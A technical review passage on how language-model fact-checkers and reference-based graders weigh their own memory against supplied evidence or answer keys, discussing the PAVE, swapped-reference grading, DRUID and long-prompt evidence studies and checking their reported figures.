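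The PAVE researchers conclude that models accept new facts more readily than they revise wrong beliefs. They rely on the odds of influence, which for wrong prior verdicts are the correction rate divided by its complement:

$$OI=\frac{CR}{1-CR}$$

Five of the 28 printed odds for wrong prior verdicts don't match the correction rates beside them, and the researchers use three of the five to support this conclusion. For unsure errors, they give GPT-4o-mini odds of 9.23 on new events and 0.35 on older claims, a ratio of about 26. The printed rates, 68.25% and 57.59%, imply odds of 2.15 and 1.36, a ratio of less than 2. For Llama 3 8B, the correction instead raises the odds on new events from 38.37 to about 86, based on the printed rate of 98.85%. The mistakes are probably in the odds, because the rates agree with another row of the table, which gives the resulting fall in errors.

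With the correct odds, the conclusion holds strongly for Llama and Qwen and more weakly for GPT-4o-mini. It does not hold for Gemini and Phi-4, which accepted new events less often than they corrected old errors.

### How a bias towards one label affects the scores

Every recent event in PAVE is true, so a verifier that answers "support" whenever it is given a passage would get a perfect score. Llama 3 8B came close. A fairer test would include false claims about the same events, as *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) does with facts that changed after February 16, 2026. Its claims give either the current value or the outdated one, so a verifier that supports every claim gets the outdated ones wrong.

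PAVE's older claims include false ones, but this may not solve the problem because the two labels are far from balanced. Only about 30% of the claims in the three source collections are true, excluding those that QuanTemp marks as conflicting. Suppose a verifier answers "support" whenever it is given text, and its prior verdicts were right equally often on true and false claims. It would keep about 30% of its right verdicts and correct about 30% of its wrong ones, because its new answer is right only when the claim is true. Llama 3 8B came close to these rates, keeping 30.7% of its right verdicts and correcting 33.7% of its wrong ones.

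That match may be partly luck, since PAVE's mix of claims could differ from the mix in the full collections. But it means that a model could score low without any conflict between its memory and the evidence. A verifier that did the opposite, refuting every claim that comes with a passage, would keep 70% of its right verdicts and correct 70% of its wrong ones. Its margin would be 0.4 in each state and 0.8 in total, better than Llama 3 70B, though it would fail on every recent event. Gemini and Phi-4 had the highest overall correction rates, 52% and 53%, and accepted the fewest recent events. Separate rates for true and false claims would show how much of the ranking comes from habits like these.

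The same imbalance also weakens the researchers' conclusion that models are more confident in refuting false claims than in confirming true ones. Among confidently correct verdicts, 86% were "refute" for Mistral and over 59% for the other models. If about 70% of the claims are false, we would expect most of these verdicts to be "refute" anyway.

The meaning of the scores also depends on the task. Keeping a right belief when the passage is false is correct only in the truth task, and in the support task most of DeepSeek's 71.7% persistence would count as memory override. Correcting a wrong belief is right in both tasks, as long as the passage settles the claim. An editor who needs a verifier to check footnotes should therefore look at the correction rates and ignore the margin.

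Even for the truth task, the margin weights the two kinds of error equally. If forged and accurate passages were equally common and equally convincing, a passage would carry no information, and a verifier should keep its prior verdict. But when a search returns mostly accurate pages, failing to correct a mistake will do more damage than accepting the occasional forgery.

All seven models are small or superseded. The newest, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 32B, date from 2025.

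### Choosing the more stable source

PAVE also proposes a way to decide between memory and evidence without retraining the verifier. The method asks the verifier for a verdict several times with the claim alone and several times with the passage, and records the probability it gives to "true" each time. It then prefers the evidence unless the evidence makes the answers noticeably less stable.

Their measure of instability is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain a probability is, from 0 for a sure answer to 1 for an even chance:

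$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For $K$ samples with average $\bar p$, the divergence is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

$$JSD=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}H(p_i)$$

If all the samples are the same, the two terms are equal and the divergence is 0. The more the samples disagree, the larger it gets.

Suppose a verifier gives a claim probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95 from memory, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 after reading a passage. The memory samples are identical, so their divergence is 0. The evidence samples average 0.5, which has an entropy of 1. Their separate entropies are 0.469, 1 and 0.469, with an average of 0.646, so their divergence is 0.354. The method subtracts this from the divergence for memory:

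$$\Delta=0-0.354=-0.354$$

The researchers used a small set of other claims to set a threshold between −0.08 and −0.06. Because −0.354 is below that threshold, the verifier keeps its memory and answers "support".

If the passage had instead produced 0.1 three times, its divergence would have been 0 and the verifier would have answered "refute". The method would also follow a forgery that consistently produced such a score, so it can catch only false evidence whose scores vary between samples. Three samples of 0.5 would also have a divergence of 0, and the method would follow the evidence even though a score of 0.5 favors neither answer.

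Tests on GPT-4o-mini somewhat support the idea. When the prompt included the passage, divergence was lower for right verdicts than for wrong ones, but when it contained only the claim, divergence was about the same for both. The stability of the memory samples therefore seems to be a poor indicator of whether the memory is right.

For models that don't reveal probabilities, a variant measures how much the verdicts themselves disagree. The two versions can reach different answers, as they would on one of the researchers' own examples, a claim about arrests at school and graduation rates. Their verifier answered "support" all ten times from memory and "refute" all ten times with an inaccurate passage, but its probabilities with the passage varied widely, so the original method kept the right answer from memory. The variant would follow the passage, because both sets of verdicts were unanimous.

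The researchers compared their method with eight others:

- ImplicitSCR warns the model that the evidence may be unreliable and asks for an answer.
- ExplicitSCR shows the model its own answer and the one based on the evidence, and asks it to reason about which is right.
- InternalEval asks the model whether its own answer is true and turns to the evidence if it says no.
- ContextEval asks whether the evidence is correct and falls back on memory if the model says no.
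- InternalConf keeps the answer from memory if its probability is above a threshold.
- ContextConf does the same for the answer based on the evidence.
- TPC picks whichever answer has the higher probability.
- TACS-LR has the model delete sentences it thinks are false and answer from the rest.

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) tested all of these methods or close versions of them, and found that the two SCR methods beat adding the passage to the prompt by 17.8 points for GPT-4o mini and 24.2 points for GPT-4o. But in PAVE's comparison on GPT-4o mini, the SCR methods scored 52.7% and 59.2%, below ContextEval's 61.1%.

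Each score below is the average of a model's accuracy with correct evidence and its accuracy with incorrect evidence, using five samples from each source. The last column repeats the main test's results for accuracy without evidence.

| Verifier | Stability method | Best of the others | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.3% | 61.1% (ContextEval) | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 58.0% | 59.6% (ContextEval) | 42.3% |
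| Mistral 7B | 57.1% | 50.5% (TPC) | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 63.0% | 61.5% (ContextEval) | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1% | 62.2% (ExplicitSCR) | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.1% | 58.1% (ContextEval) | 61.3% |

The stability method scored highest on four of the six models and second on the other two, behind ContextEval on Phi-4 and ExplicitSCR on Gemini. On Qwen it scored highest overall but did worse than ContextEval when the evidence was false. Its lead on GPT-4o-mini was negligible. Its largest lead was on Mistral, where the next-best method did no better than chance. Several other methods scored below 20% there, and one scored 4.7%. Because there are only two possible labels, scores this low suggest that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

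Memory alone is a harder baseline to beat. A verifier that never reads the passage has the same accuracy whether the passage is correct or not. If the claims in this comparison resemble those in the main test, Qwen would have scored about 25 points higher by ignoring the evidence than by using the stability method, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini about 2 points higher. Llama would have gained less than a point from the method, and only Phi-4 and Mistral, which were usually wrong without evidence, would have gained much.

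## Graders that reject answers matching the reference

In reference-based grading, a model receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and only has to judge whether the two answers agree. Developers use such graders to score question-answering systems because a program that compares strings would mark "the French capital" wrong when the reference is "Paris". The task is the same as the support task, except that the evidence is just a name or a number. The grader should use the reference even if it conflicts with the model's own belief, whereas in PAVE it may be reasonable for a verifier to keep its belief.

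A good reference can make up for a lot of what a grader doesn't know. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) had models grade answers to maths, reasoning and finance questions. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with human annotators better when it had human-written references (a kappa of 0.63) than GPT-4o did with references it had written itself (0.52). But a reference only helps if the grader uses it, and GPT-4o didn't when it rejected the answer about toothache that matched the reference.

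To find out how often this happens, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave thirteen graders false references.

### Four pairings for each question

The researchers took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), PopQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. For random swaps, they replaced the reference answer with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, for example changing the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. For plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote believable wrong answers, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland. The researchers kept these only if none of the thirteen graders judged them true.

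GPT-4o then wrote one candidate answer based on the original reference and another based on the swapped one. Pairing each answer with each reference gives four combinations per question. In a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the random swap replaced the correct answer, Shere Khan, with the actor Bing Russell. The table shows the right grade for each combination and the grades that three imaginary graders would give. The first grader ignores the reference, the second accepts an answer only if it matches the reference and is true, and the third accepts an answer that meets either condition.

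| Reference | Candidate | Right grade | Memory only | Match and truth | Match or truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect | correct | incorrect | correct |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct | incorrect | incorrect | correct |

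Accuracy is the share of right grades over both candidates, and the researchers' main measure is how far it drops when the reference changes:

$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{swapped}}$$

All three imaginary graders score 100% with the original reference. With Bing Russell as the reference, the memory-only grader gets both grades wrong, so its gap is 100 points. The other two each get one grade right, so their gaps are 50 points, although they make opposite mistakes.

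### Thirteen graders under random swaps

On SciQ, random swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. On PopQA, the two models lost less, 27.1 and 13.5 points. Lee and colleagues point out that PopQA mostly asks "who" questions, which still make sense with another person's name as the answer. Qwen3 30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% on SciQ, but the version trained to reason before it answers fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 lost 0.4 to 2.8 points, depending on the dataset.

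The researchers report substantial drops for every grader and conclude that greater capacity doesn't fix the problem. If capacity means the number of parameters, their data mostly support this. On NQ-Open, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 30.4 for the 32B model and 24.2 for the 72B. But GPT-5 lost only 2.8 points, which is not substantial and makes it hard to call the failure a fundamental limitation of language-model graders. Size also seems to help among models trained to reason, since the SciQ gap was 40.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 13.8 for the 30-billion one.

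GPT-5 did worse when the swap also changed the type of answer, so that the reference for a question about a goalkeeper might be "Paris". Its accuracy on NQ-Open fell from 89.3% with the genuine reference, which is already low, to 77.2% with the swapped one. The grading prompt has a third label, "not attempted", for answers that neither contain the reference nor contradict it, and GPT-5 may have given some of these odd answers that label.

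The average doesn't show which mistakes a grader makes. The next table gives the share of correct grades on SciQ when the reference was false. "Accepted match" covers candidate answers that repeat the false reference, and "rejected truth" covers those that give the true answer.

| Grader | Accepted match, random | Rejected truth, random | Accepted match, plausible | Rejected truth, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
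| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% | 60.5% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 42.1% | 94.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.3% | 91.2% | 83.8% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 92.7% | 24.0% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 14.7% | 83.9% | 81.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 94.4% | 74.6% | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% | 99.8% | 96.4% |

Under random swaps, GPT-4o behaved much like the grader that accepts only answers that are true and match the reference. It rejected 86% of the answers that matched the reference, even though it had written those answers itself and models tend to favour their own text. But it also rejected most of the true answers, so it was still using the reference. Llama 3.3 70B came closer to grading from memory alone.

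The small reasoning version of Qwen3 makes the opposite mistake. It accepts nearly every answer that matches the reference, but it fails to reject three-quarters of the true answers that don't match. Its overall accuracy is 58.3%, hardly better than the 54.7% of the version without reasoning. On a benchmark, the reasoning version would give credit to systems that don't give the reference answer, while the version without reasoning would mark down systems that do.

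### Memory or an absurd answer key

Lee and colleagues argue that graders fail because they rely more on their memory than on the reference. In their most direct test, they asked each grader the question, kept the cases where its answer differed from the dataset's, and used the grader's own answer as the swapped reference. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, the dataset's answer is "separationism" and GPT-4o's was "secularism". On NQ-Open, the gap nearly disappeared for these items.

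This shows that graders can do the task when the swapped reference matches their beliefs. But on these items, the original reference contradicts those beliefs. If disagreement alone caused the errors, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference, producing a gap in the other direction. The near-zero gap means the graders did about equally well with both references. Perhaps they held these beliefs weakly, as Kortukov and colleagues' models seem to have done with their wrong answers. Or perhaps answers as close as "separationism" and "secularism" both looked reasonable.

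The researchers also varied the fame of the person they swapped in. Every grader had a larger gap when the false reference named someone famous, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, than when it named someone obscure. The graders are clearly drawing on memory, but not necessarily memory of the right answer. A grader can have learned enough about Dwayne Johnson to reject him as the answer without having learned that John Hurt played the part.

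On FreshQA, gaps were smaller for fast-changing facts than for stable ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because models have weaker memories of changing facts. A grader might also treat an unfamiliar reference as newer than its training data, which wouldn't make sense for a stable fact such as who Mowgli's enemy is.

These results could also arise because the grader treats an obviously wrong reference as an error in the answer key. A human marker who found Bing Russell in the key would probably do the same, or at least tell someone, but the grading prompt gives the grader no way to flag a bad reference.

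The plausible swaps help separate the two readings because those references contradict every grader's belief without being absurd. GPT-4o's gap shrank from 48.7 to 22.0 points on SciQ, from 37.3 to 13.0 on NQ-Open, from 27.1 to 10.9 on PopQA and from 32.8 to 8.4 on FreshQA. So more than half of the original gap on each dataset probably came from the absurdity of the references. The rest is harder to explain that way, because GPT-4o still rejected about 40% of the SciQ answers that matched a believable reference.

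A small gap under plausible swaps doesn't always mean that a grader follows the reference. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 9.2 points on SciQ, but its accuracy was only 73.2% before the swap. Even with the genuine reference, it rejected the plausible wrong answer less than half the time. It was already so lenient that swapping the reference couldn't lower its accuracy much further.

Krumdick and colleagues' earlier results also suggest that graders follow a false reference when it looks credible and set it aside when it obviously doesn't belong. They had people edit correct references so that the final answer was wrong but the style stayed the same. The graders then marked many correct responses as wrong, which means they were following the edited references. References taken from unrelated questions didn't have this effect. In one comparison, GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels was 0.69 with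 correct references, 0.50 with unrelated ones, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with edited ones. In a few cases, a grader recognized that an edited reference was wrong and overruled it. Many of these questions need calculation, though, so a grader can catch the error by working out the answer rather than remembering it.

### Instructions, examples and reasoning

The absurdity of a reference is a weaker excuse for rejecting a matching answer if the prompt explicitly tells the grader to follow the reference. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. A strict prompt warned the model that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it not to override the reference with outside knowledge. Another included worked examples in which an answer matching a false reference was graded "correct". A step-by-step prompt asked for up to five points of reasoning before the grade, and a further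 version took a majority vote over several such answers. The table gives the gap in points for each prompt.

| Dataset and swap | Standard | Strict instruction | Worked examples | Step by step | Step by step with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
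| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The strict instruction reduced the random-swap gap by 9 to 15 points but the plausible-swap gap by less than 2. This is roughly what we would expect if GPT-4o had been overruling some absurd references on purpose and stopped when told to. The remaining errors need another explanation, since the prompt had ruled out any misunderstanding about the task. The worked examples showed GPT-4o exactly the situation it was about to face, but they helped surprisingly little and slightly widened every gap under plausible swaps.

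Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap on all four datasets when the false reference was plausible. When the false reference was random, reasoning widened the gap on three of them, most of all on SciQ, where it rose from 48.7 to 66.2 points. There, reasoning made GPT-4o behave more like a grader that ignores the reference. A grader that rejects every answer under a false reference has a gap of at most 50 points, so to reach 66.2, GPT-4o must have failed to reject at least 32% of the true answers that didn't match the reference, compared with 14.5% under the standard prompt.

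In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan. It then marked the matching candidate incorrect. Lee and colleagues read 50 such explanations and found an appeal to outside knowledge in all of them. However, they had picked only cases where reasoning turned a right grade into a wrong one, so their finding shows how these errors happen but not how often. When the reference is plausible, the grader has less to object to and may use the same few lines of reasoning to compare the two answers.

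On SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B had a gap of 13.8 points under random swaps, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version, and GPT-5, another reasoning model, did better still. Trained reasoning may therefore help where prompted reasoning hurts, but Lee and colleagues report step-by-step prompting only for GPT-4o, and the two Qwen3 versions differ in more than whether they reason. A fairer test would use the same step-by-step prompt on the ordinary Qwen3 model. The researchers also didn't combine reasoning with the strict instruction, which might have stopped GPT-4o from rejecting the reference answers.

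Prompt wording alone can also change the gap a lot. With a grading prompt from an earlier paper, GPT-4o's SciQ gap was 74.3 points under random swaps and 44.0 under plausible ones. Training on references may work better than rewording the prompt. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, found that the graders they trained did poorly when trained without references and then given one, or the reverse. Training on both kinds of example reduced the problem.

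### Outdated and deliberately false answer keys

Real answer keys can go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined several benchmarks and found that 24% to 64% of the answers to their time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark, were outdated by July 2025.

Suppose an answer key still lists Andy Jassy as chief executive of Amazon Web Services, and a system answers Matt Garman. A grader that follows the key marks the system wrong. A grader that remembers Garman may mark it right, which is better if the goal is to test whether the system is up to date. But the score then depends on when the grader's training data ended, so two laboratories using different graders can get different results from the same answers. If someone corrects the key but the grader is old, it may reject "Garman" even though that answer matches the key. The FreshQA results suggest that this second error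 is less common than the random swaps would imply, because graders followed the reference more often on facts that change.

Some reference answers were wrong from the start. Krumdick and colleagues examined the references for 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. References can also be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based grading of 624 answers was too lenient in 5 cases and too strict in 66, mostly where the reference left out an acceptable answer. A grader that follows every reference exactly will repeat these mistakes, so developers need to fix the references rather than rely on the grader to overrule them only when they are wrong.

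Benchmarks with deliberately false answers need a grader that follows the reference even when it is false. In a test like Longpre and colleagues', a system that reads the altered passage and answers "Taiwan" is correct. If GPT-4o is the grader, it may mark that answer wrong, and the system will appear to rely on memory more than it does. Comparing strings is safer when the answers are short. Developers who need a model as the grader can first give it candidates that copy the false reference and count how many it rejects.

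Graders usually follow the reference when it is genuine. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave four models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, candidates that copied the genuine reference word for word, and the models accepted 94% to 100% of them. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a manual check of 30 grades given by Gemini 2.5 Flash found one error. On the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", Gemini ignored the reference and accepted an answer that was right under a more obvious reading of the question. Thirty grades are too few to estimate an error rate, but graders evidently override the reference much less often when it is correct.

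Zhang cites the swapped-reference experiment but doesn't repeat it, and no one seems to have published a replication on the models of late 2026. GPT-5's results give some reason to expect these models to do well, at least with short answers.

Wrongful rejections do more damage when developers train models on the grades. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a grader without references rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on its grades then refused to name 98% of the other former states' capitals it knew. When the grader could see the reference, the trained model kept answering questions about all of them.

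## Evidence from real searches and in long prompts

Most experiments that set a model's memory against a passage used one that researchers had altered or invented. A fact-checker gets whatever a search returns, which may be long, vague or only loosely related to the claim. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built the DRUID dataset to test whether findings from artificial passages hold for real ones (*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*).

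### Real claims and the passages a search returns

DRUID has 1,329 claims in English from seven sources, including PolitiFact, a Northern Irish fact-checking site and a collection of claims about disputed territories. Each claim comes with up to five passages. One is the fact-checkers' summary of their article. For the rest, the researchers took the top 20 results from Google and from Bing, split the pages into paragraphs and used a ranking model to choose the paragraphs closest to the claim. They combined up to three paragraphs from the same page into a passage of at most 300 words.

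Two crowdworkers judged each of the 5,490 passages against its claim without using outside knowledge, so the labels fit the support task. Their agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. About half of the passages a good search returned could not settle the claim, with 2,730 relevant but insufficient and 91 irrelevant. Of the rest, 1,760 refuted the claim and 909 supported it.

Real passages also contradict each other. For 451 of the claims, one passage supported the claim and another refuted it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses DRUID claims with pairs of passages and has a model explain how agreements and disagreements between them affect its certainty.

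One claim in CounterFact, a popular artificial dataset, is "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC". The supporting passage repeats the claim word for word, and the refuting passage replaces "BBC" with "Google". CounterFact passages average 45 characters, compared with 745 in DRUID. About 37% of DRUID passages contain hedging words, compared with almost none in CounterFact.

Claims in DRUID are easier to check than fresh claims in one respect, because the verifier can often read someone else's verdict. About 41% of the dataset's passages come from fact-checking sites, and half appeared after the claim was made.

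### Do artificial sets exaggerate conflict?

Hagström and colleagues asked two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, to judge each claim with and without the passage. They counted a conflict when the model's verdict without the passage was "true" and the passage refuted the claim, or the reverse. They also tested the models on the CounterFact and ConflictQA datasets. ConflictQA contains the fluent passages that Xie and colleagues made.

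To measure how far a passage moved the model, they used the probabilities of its three possible answers, "true", "false" and "none". If an answer $t$ has probability $p_0$ without the passage and $p_1$ with it, the scaled change is:

$$\Delta_t=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0} & \text{if } p_1\ge p_0\\[2mm]\dfrac{p_1-p_0}{p_0} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The score, called ACU, averages the three changes after reversing the sign for the answers that should become less likely:

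$$ACU=\frac{1}{3}\sum_t D_t\,\Delta_t$$

$D_t$ is 1 for the answer the passage supports and −1 for the other two. In one CounterFact example, a passage refutes the claim that the Danish Outdoor Council has its headquarters in Perth. Llama's probability for "false" rose from 0.69 to 0.84, while "none" fell from 0.17 to 0.15 and "true" from 0.14 to 0.01. The scaled changes are 0.48, −0.12 and −0.93, so the score is 0.51. A negative score means the model's probabilities moved away from the answer the passage supports.

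The table gives Llama's results. The published tables print the sum of the three changes, so the scores are those figures divided by three.

| Passages | Conflict with prior verdict | Average ACU |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, supporting | 97.4% | 0.37 |
| CounterFact, refuting | 2.6% | 0.13 |
| ConflictQA, supporting | 28.8% | 0.55 |
| ConflictQA, refuting | 71.2% | −0.07 |
| DRUID, supporting | 58.1% | 0.13 |
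| DRUID, refuting | 7.1% | 0.43 |

The researchers conclude that conflict is less common in real data, citing rates of 97% for CounterFact, 71% for ConflictQA and 58% for DRUID. Each rate covers only the supporting or only the opposing passages, whichever conflict more often with what the model remembers. When both kinds are counted, the artificial sets, CounterFact and ConflictQA, have a rate of 50%, almost inevitably, because they pair every claim with one passage for it and one against. DRUID's rate is about 24% among passages that settle the claim and 12% among all passages, so the artificial sets do exaggerate conflict, by a factor of two to four.

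Many of the DRUID conflicts may not involve a remembered fact. Llama's counts imply that it called about 82% of the claims false before it was given a passage. If a model calls most claims false, its answers will conflict with most supporting passages and few refuting ones, regardless of what it learned about the claims in training.

Conflict alone doesn't explain how much Llama used a passage, either. Llama made less use of the side that conflicted more on ConflictQA and DRUID, but more use of it on CounterFact. The supporting CounterFact passages repeat the claim word for word, which probably makes them easy to match.

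Before reading the 909 DRUID passages that supported a claim, Llama had called the claim false in 528 cases. Afterwards it answered "refuted" in only 124, so it kept its old verdict in at most 23% of these conflicts. It answered "none" in another 285 cases, although that had been its prior verdict in only 11. Most of its errors on supporting passages were therefore new abstentions, which look more like judgments that the passage was insufficient than effects of memory.

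Insufficient passages were a bigger problem. Llama correctly answered "none" for 1,226 of the 2,045, but it answered "refuted" for 600. Some of those passages lean towards refuting the claim, so Llama may have read too much into them, or it may have kept its usual verdict of "false". Either way, when a search returns many insufficient passages, they give a verifier far more chances to fall back on a prior verdict than direct contradictions do.

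### Which passages Llama and Pythia used

No single property of a passage predicted well how much the models used it. Both models followed refuting passages more when they came from fact-checking sites. Hagström and colleagues suggest that such articles address the claim directly and in assertive language. Llama made less use of long refuting passages. Word overlap between claim and passage made little difference, although it had mattered for supporting passages in ConflictQA. References to outside sources also made little difference. These are correlations, and a fact-check differs from an ordinary web page in many ways.

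Adding three worked examples to the prompt had a larger effect. It raised Llama's average score from 0.11 to 0.28 on DRUID, from 0.19 to 0.25 on CounterFact and from 0.19 to 0.24 on ConflictQA. The researchers say that artificial datasets exaggerate how much models use context, but for Llama this is true only without the examples.

### Techniques that work on artificial conflicts

If the artificial sets are unrepresentative, fixes developed on them may not transfer. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven techniques on 11 models to see how they changed the models' use of a passage. The techniques included tuned prompts, further training, adjustments to the model's internals or output probabilities, and a "multi-agent" method that checks relevance and faithfulness in separate steps. When the passage is relevant, the score is the share of answers that match it. When the passage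 is irrelevant, the score is the share of answers that stay the same as those given without a passage.

On CounterFact, tuned prompts raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on conflicting passages from 2.6% to 100% and GPT-4.1's from 25.7% to 95.6%. On DRUID, they raised GPT-4.1's score only from 47.0% to 60.7% and lowered GPT-4.1 mini's from 51.8% to 44.7%. Further training raised the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 25.9% to 62.3% on CounterFact but cut it from 57.1% to 13.2% on DRUID. No technique did well on every kind of passage.

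Part of the improvement on CounterFact came from fixing a poor starting prompt, which gave the model a sentence to complete and no instructions, whereas the DRUID prompt already had instructions and examples. "Conflicting" also means something different on DRUID, where the right response is often to abstain. For example, one DRUID claim was that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer. The passage said that experts expect these cancers to become less common as vaccinated adolescents age. The dataset treats this as insufficient evidence, so Qwen 2.5 7B lost credit for answering "false", though many readers would say the passage refutes the claim.

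When a CounterFact passage contradicted their memory, models in the relevance checks often replied that "X is Y, not Z" and called the passage irrelevant, even though the prompt told them to ignore what they remembered. The instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B accepted only 11% of these passages as relevant, while GPT-4.1 accepted 82%. Hagström and colleagues found this tendency weaker on DRUID's longer passages.

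### Evidence buried in a long prompt

A model is unlikely to overlook DRUID passages because they are short, but it might overlook evidence in a long prompt. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) placed gold evidence within irrelevant text to test how much its position mattered.

The researchers used 4,000 claims from HOVER, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles; 4,000 from FEVEROUS, which draws on Wikipedia text and tables; and 907 from Climate-FEVER. Five open models labelled each claim as supported or refuted and could not abstain. The researchers first gave the models each claim alone, then with its gold evidence. Finally, they placed the evidence at 11 positions within Wikipedia's article on llamas, in prompts of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

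Without evidence, the models' accuracy was 53% to 64% on HOVER, 61% to 64% on FEVEROUS and 72% to 83% on Climate-FEVER. The published precision and recall imply that about 72% of Climate-FEVER claims share one label, so Llama 3.1 8B, at 72%, did no better than always giving that label would.

Giving models only the gold evidence added 14 to 20 points on FEVEROUS but only 1 to 10 on HOVER, where no model got above 65%. The prompt contained nothing else that could hide the evidence, so most of these errors must have another cause. Combining facts from several articles is difficult, and memory may also have interfered.

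Longer prompts generally lowered accuracy, though both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. The next table gives accuracy on FEVEROUS, with ranges from the worst prompt length to the best.

| Model | Claim alone | Evidence alone | Evidence at the start | Evidence in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 76% | 56–70% | 46–53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 69–75% | 52–63% |
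| Qwen3 8B | 61% | 81% | 79–80% | 55–69% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 82% | 80–84% | 76–83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83–84% | 71–83% |

Again, models usually did better when the evidence came at the end, but Qwen3 32B did worst there, at 70%. The larger models were much less sensitive to position, and Llama 3.1 70B lost almost nothing when the evidence came first.

The passage's wording and the model's memory stayed the same throughout, so a drop in accuracy when the passage moves from the start of the prompt to the middle means the model failed to use the evidence in its new position. This doesn't necessarily mean the model answered from memory instead. If it had, accuracy should have fallen to about the claim-alone score, but Llama 3.1 8B fell well below it.

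Climate-FEVER has more extreme cases. With the evidence 80% of the way through the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B fell as low as 33%, compared with 75% for the claim alone, and Qwen3 8B also fell to 33%, compared with 79%. Always giving the rarer label would score about 28%. On FEVEROUS, where the labels are roughly balanced, the smaller models' lowest scores are close to the 50% they would get by always giving the same label. These totals don't establish the cause, but they are consistent with a model settling on one label when most of the prompt is about llamas and it can't answer that it found nothing relevant.

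Bernardelle and colleagues report that Qwen3 32B, the steadiest model, on average scored higher with evidence than with the claim alone, at every evidence position and prompt length. But when the evidence was 80% of the way through the prompt, its best score was 57% on HOVER and 77% on Climate-FEVER, below the 64% and 82% it scored with no evidence.

### Telling a missed passage from an overruled one

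Suppose a verifier remembers Andy Jassy as chief executive of Amazon Web Services, and the passage naming Matt Garman is in the middle of a 16,000-token prompt. It returns "refuted". Four controls would help to find out why:

| Control | Passage missed | Passage misread | Passage overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move it to the start | Verdict often becomes correct | Error usually remains | Error usually remains |
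| Remove the other text | Verdict often becomes correct | Error usually remains | Error usually remains |
| Ask for the decisive sentence and its meaning | Wrong sentence, or none | Right sentence, wrong meaning | Right sentence and meaning, then rejection |
| Compare with the prior verdict | Falls back on memory or a default label | Errors occur even when memory agrees with the passage | Errors concentrate where memory disagrees |

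If moving the Garman passage to the start changes the verdict from "refuted" to "supported", the verifier had probably missed the passage. If the verdict is still wrong when the verifier is given only that passage, the quotation should help show whether it misread the passage or understood it but rejected it.

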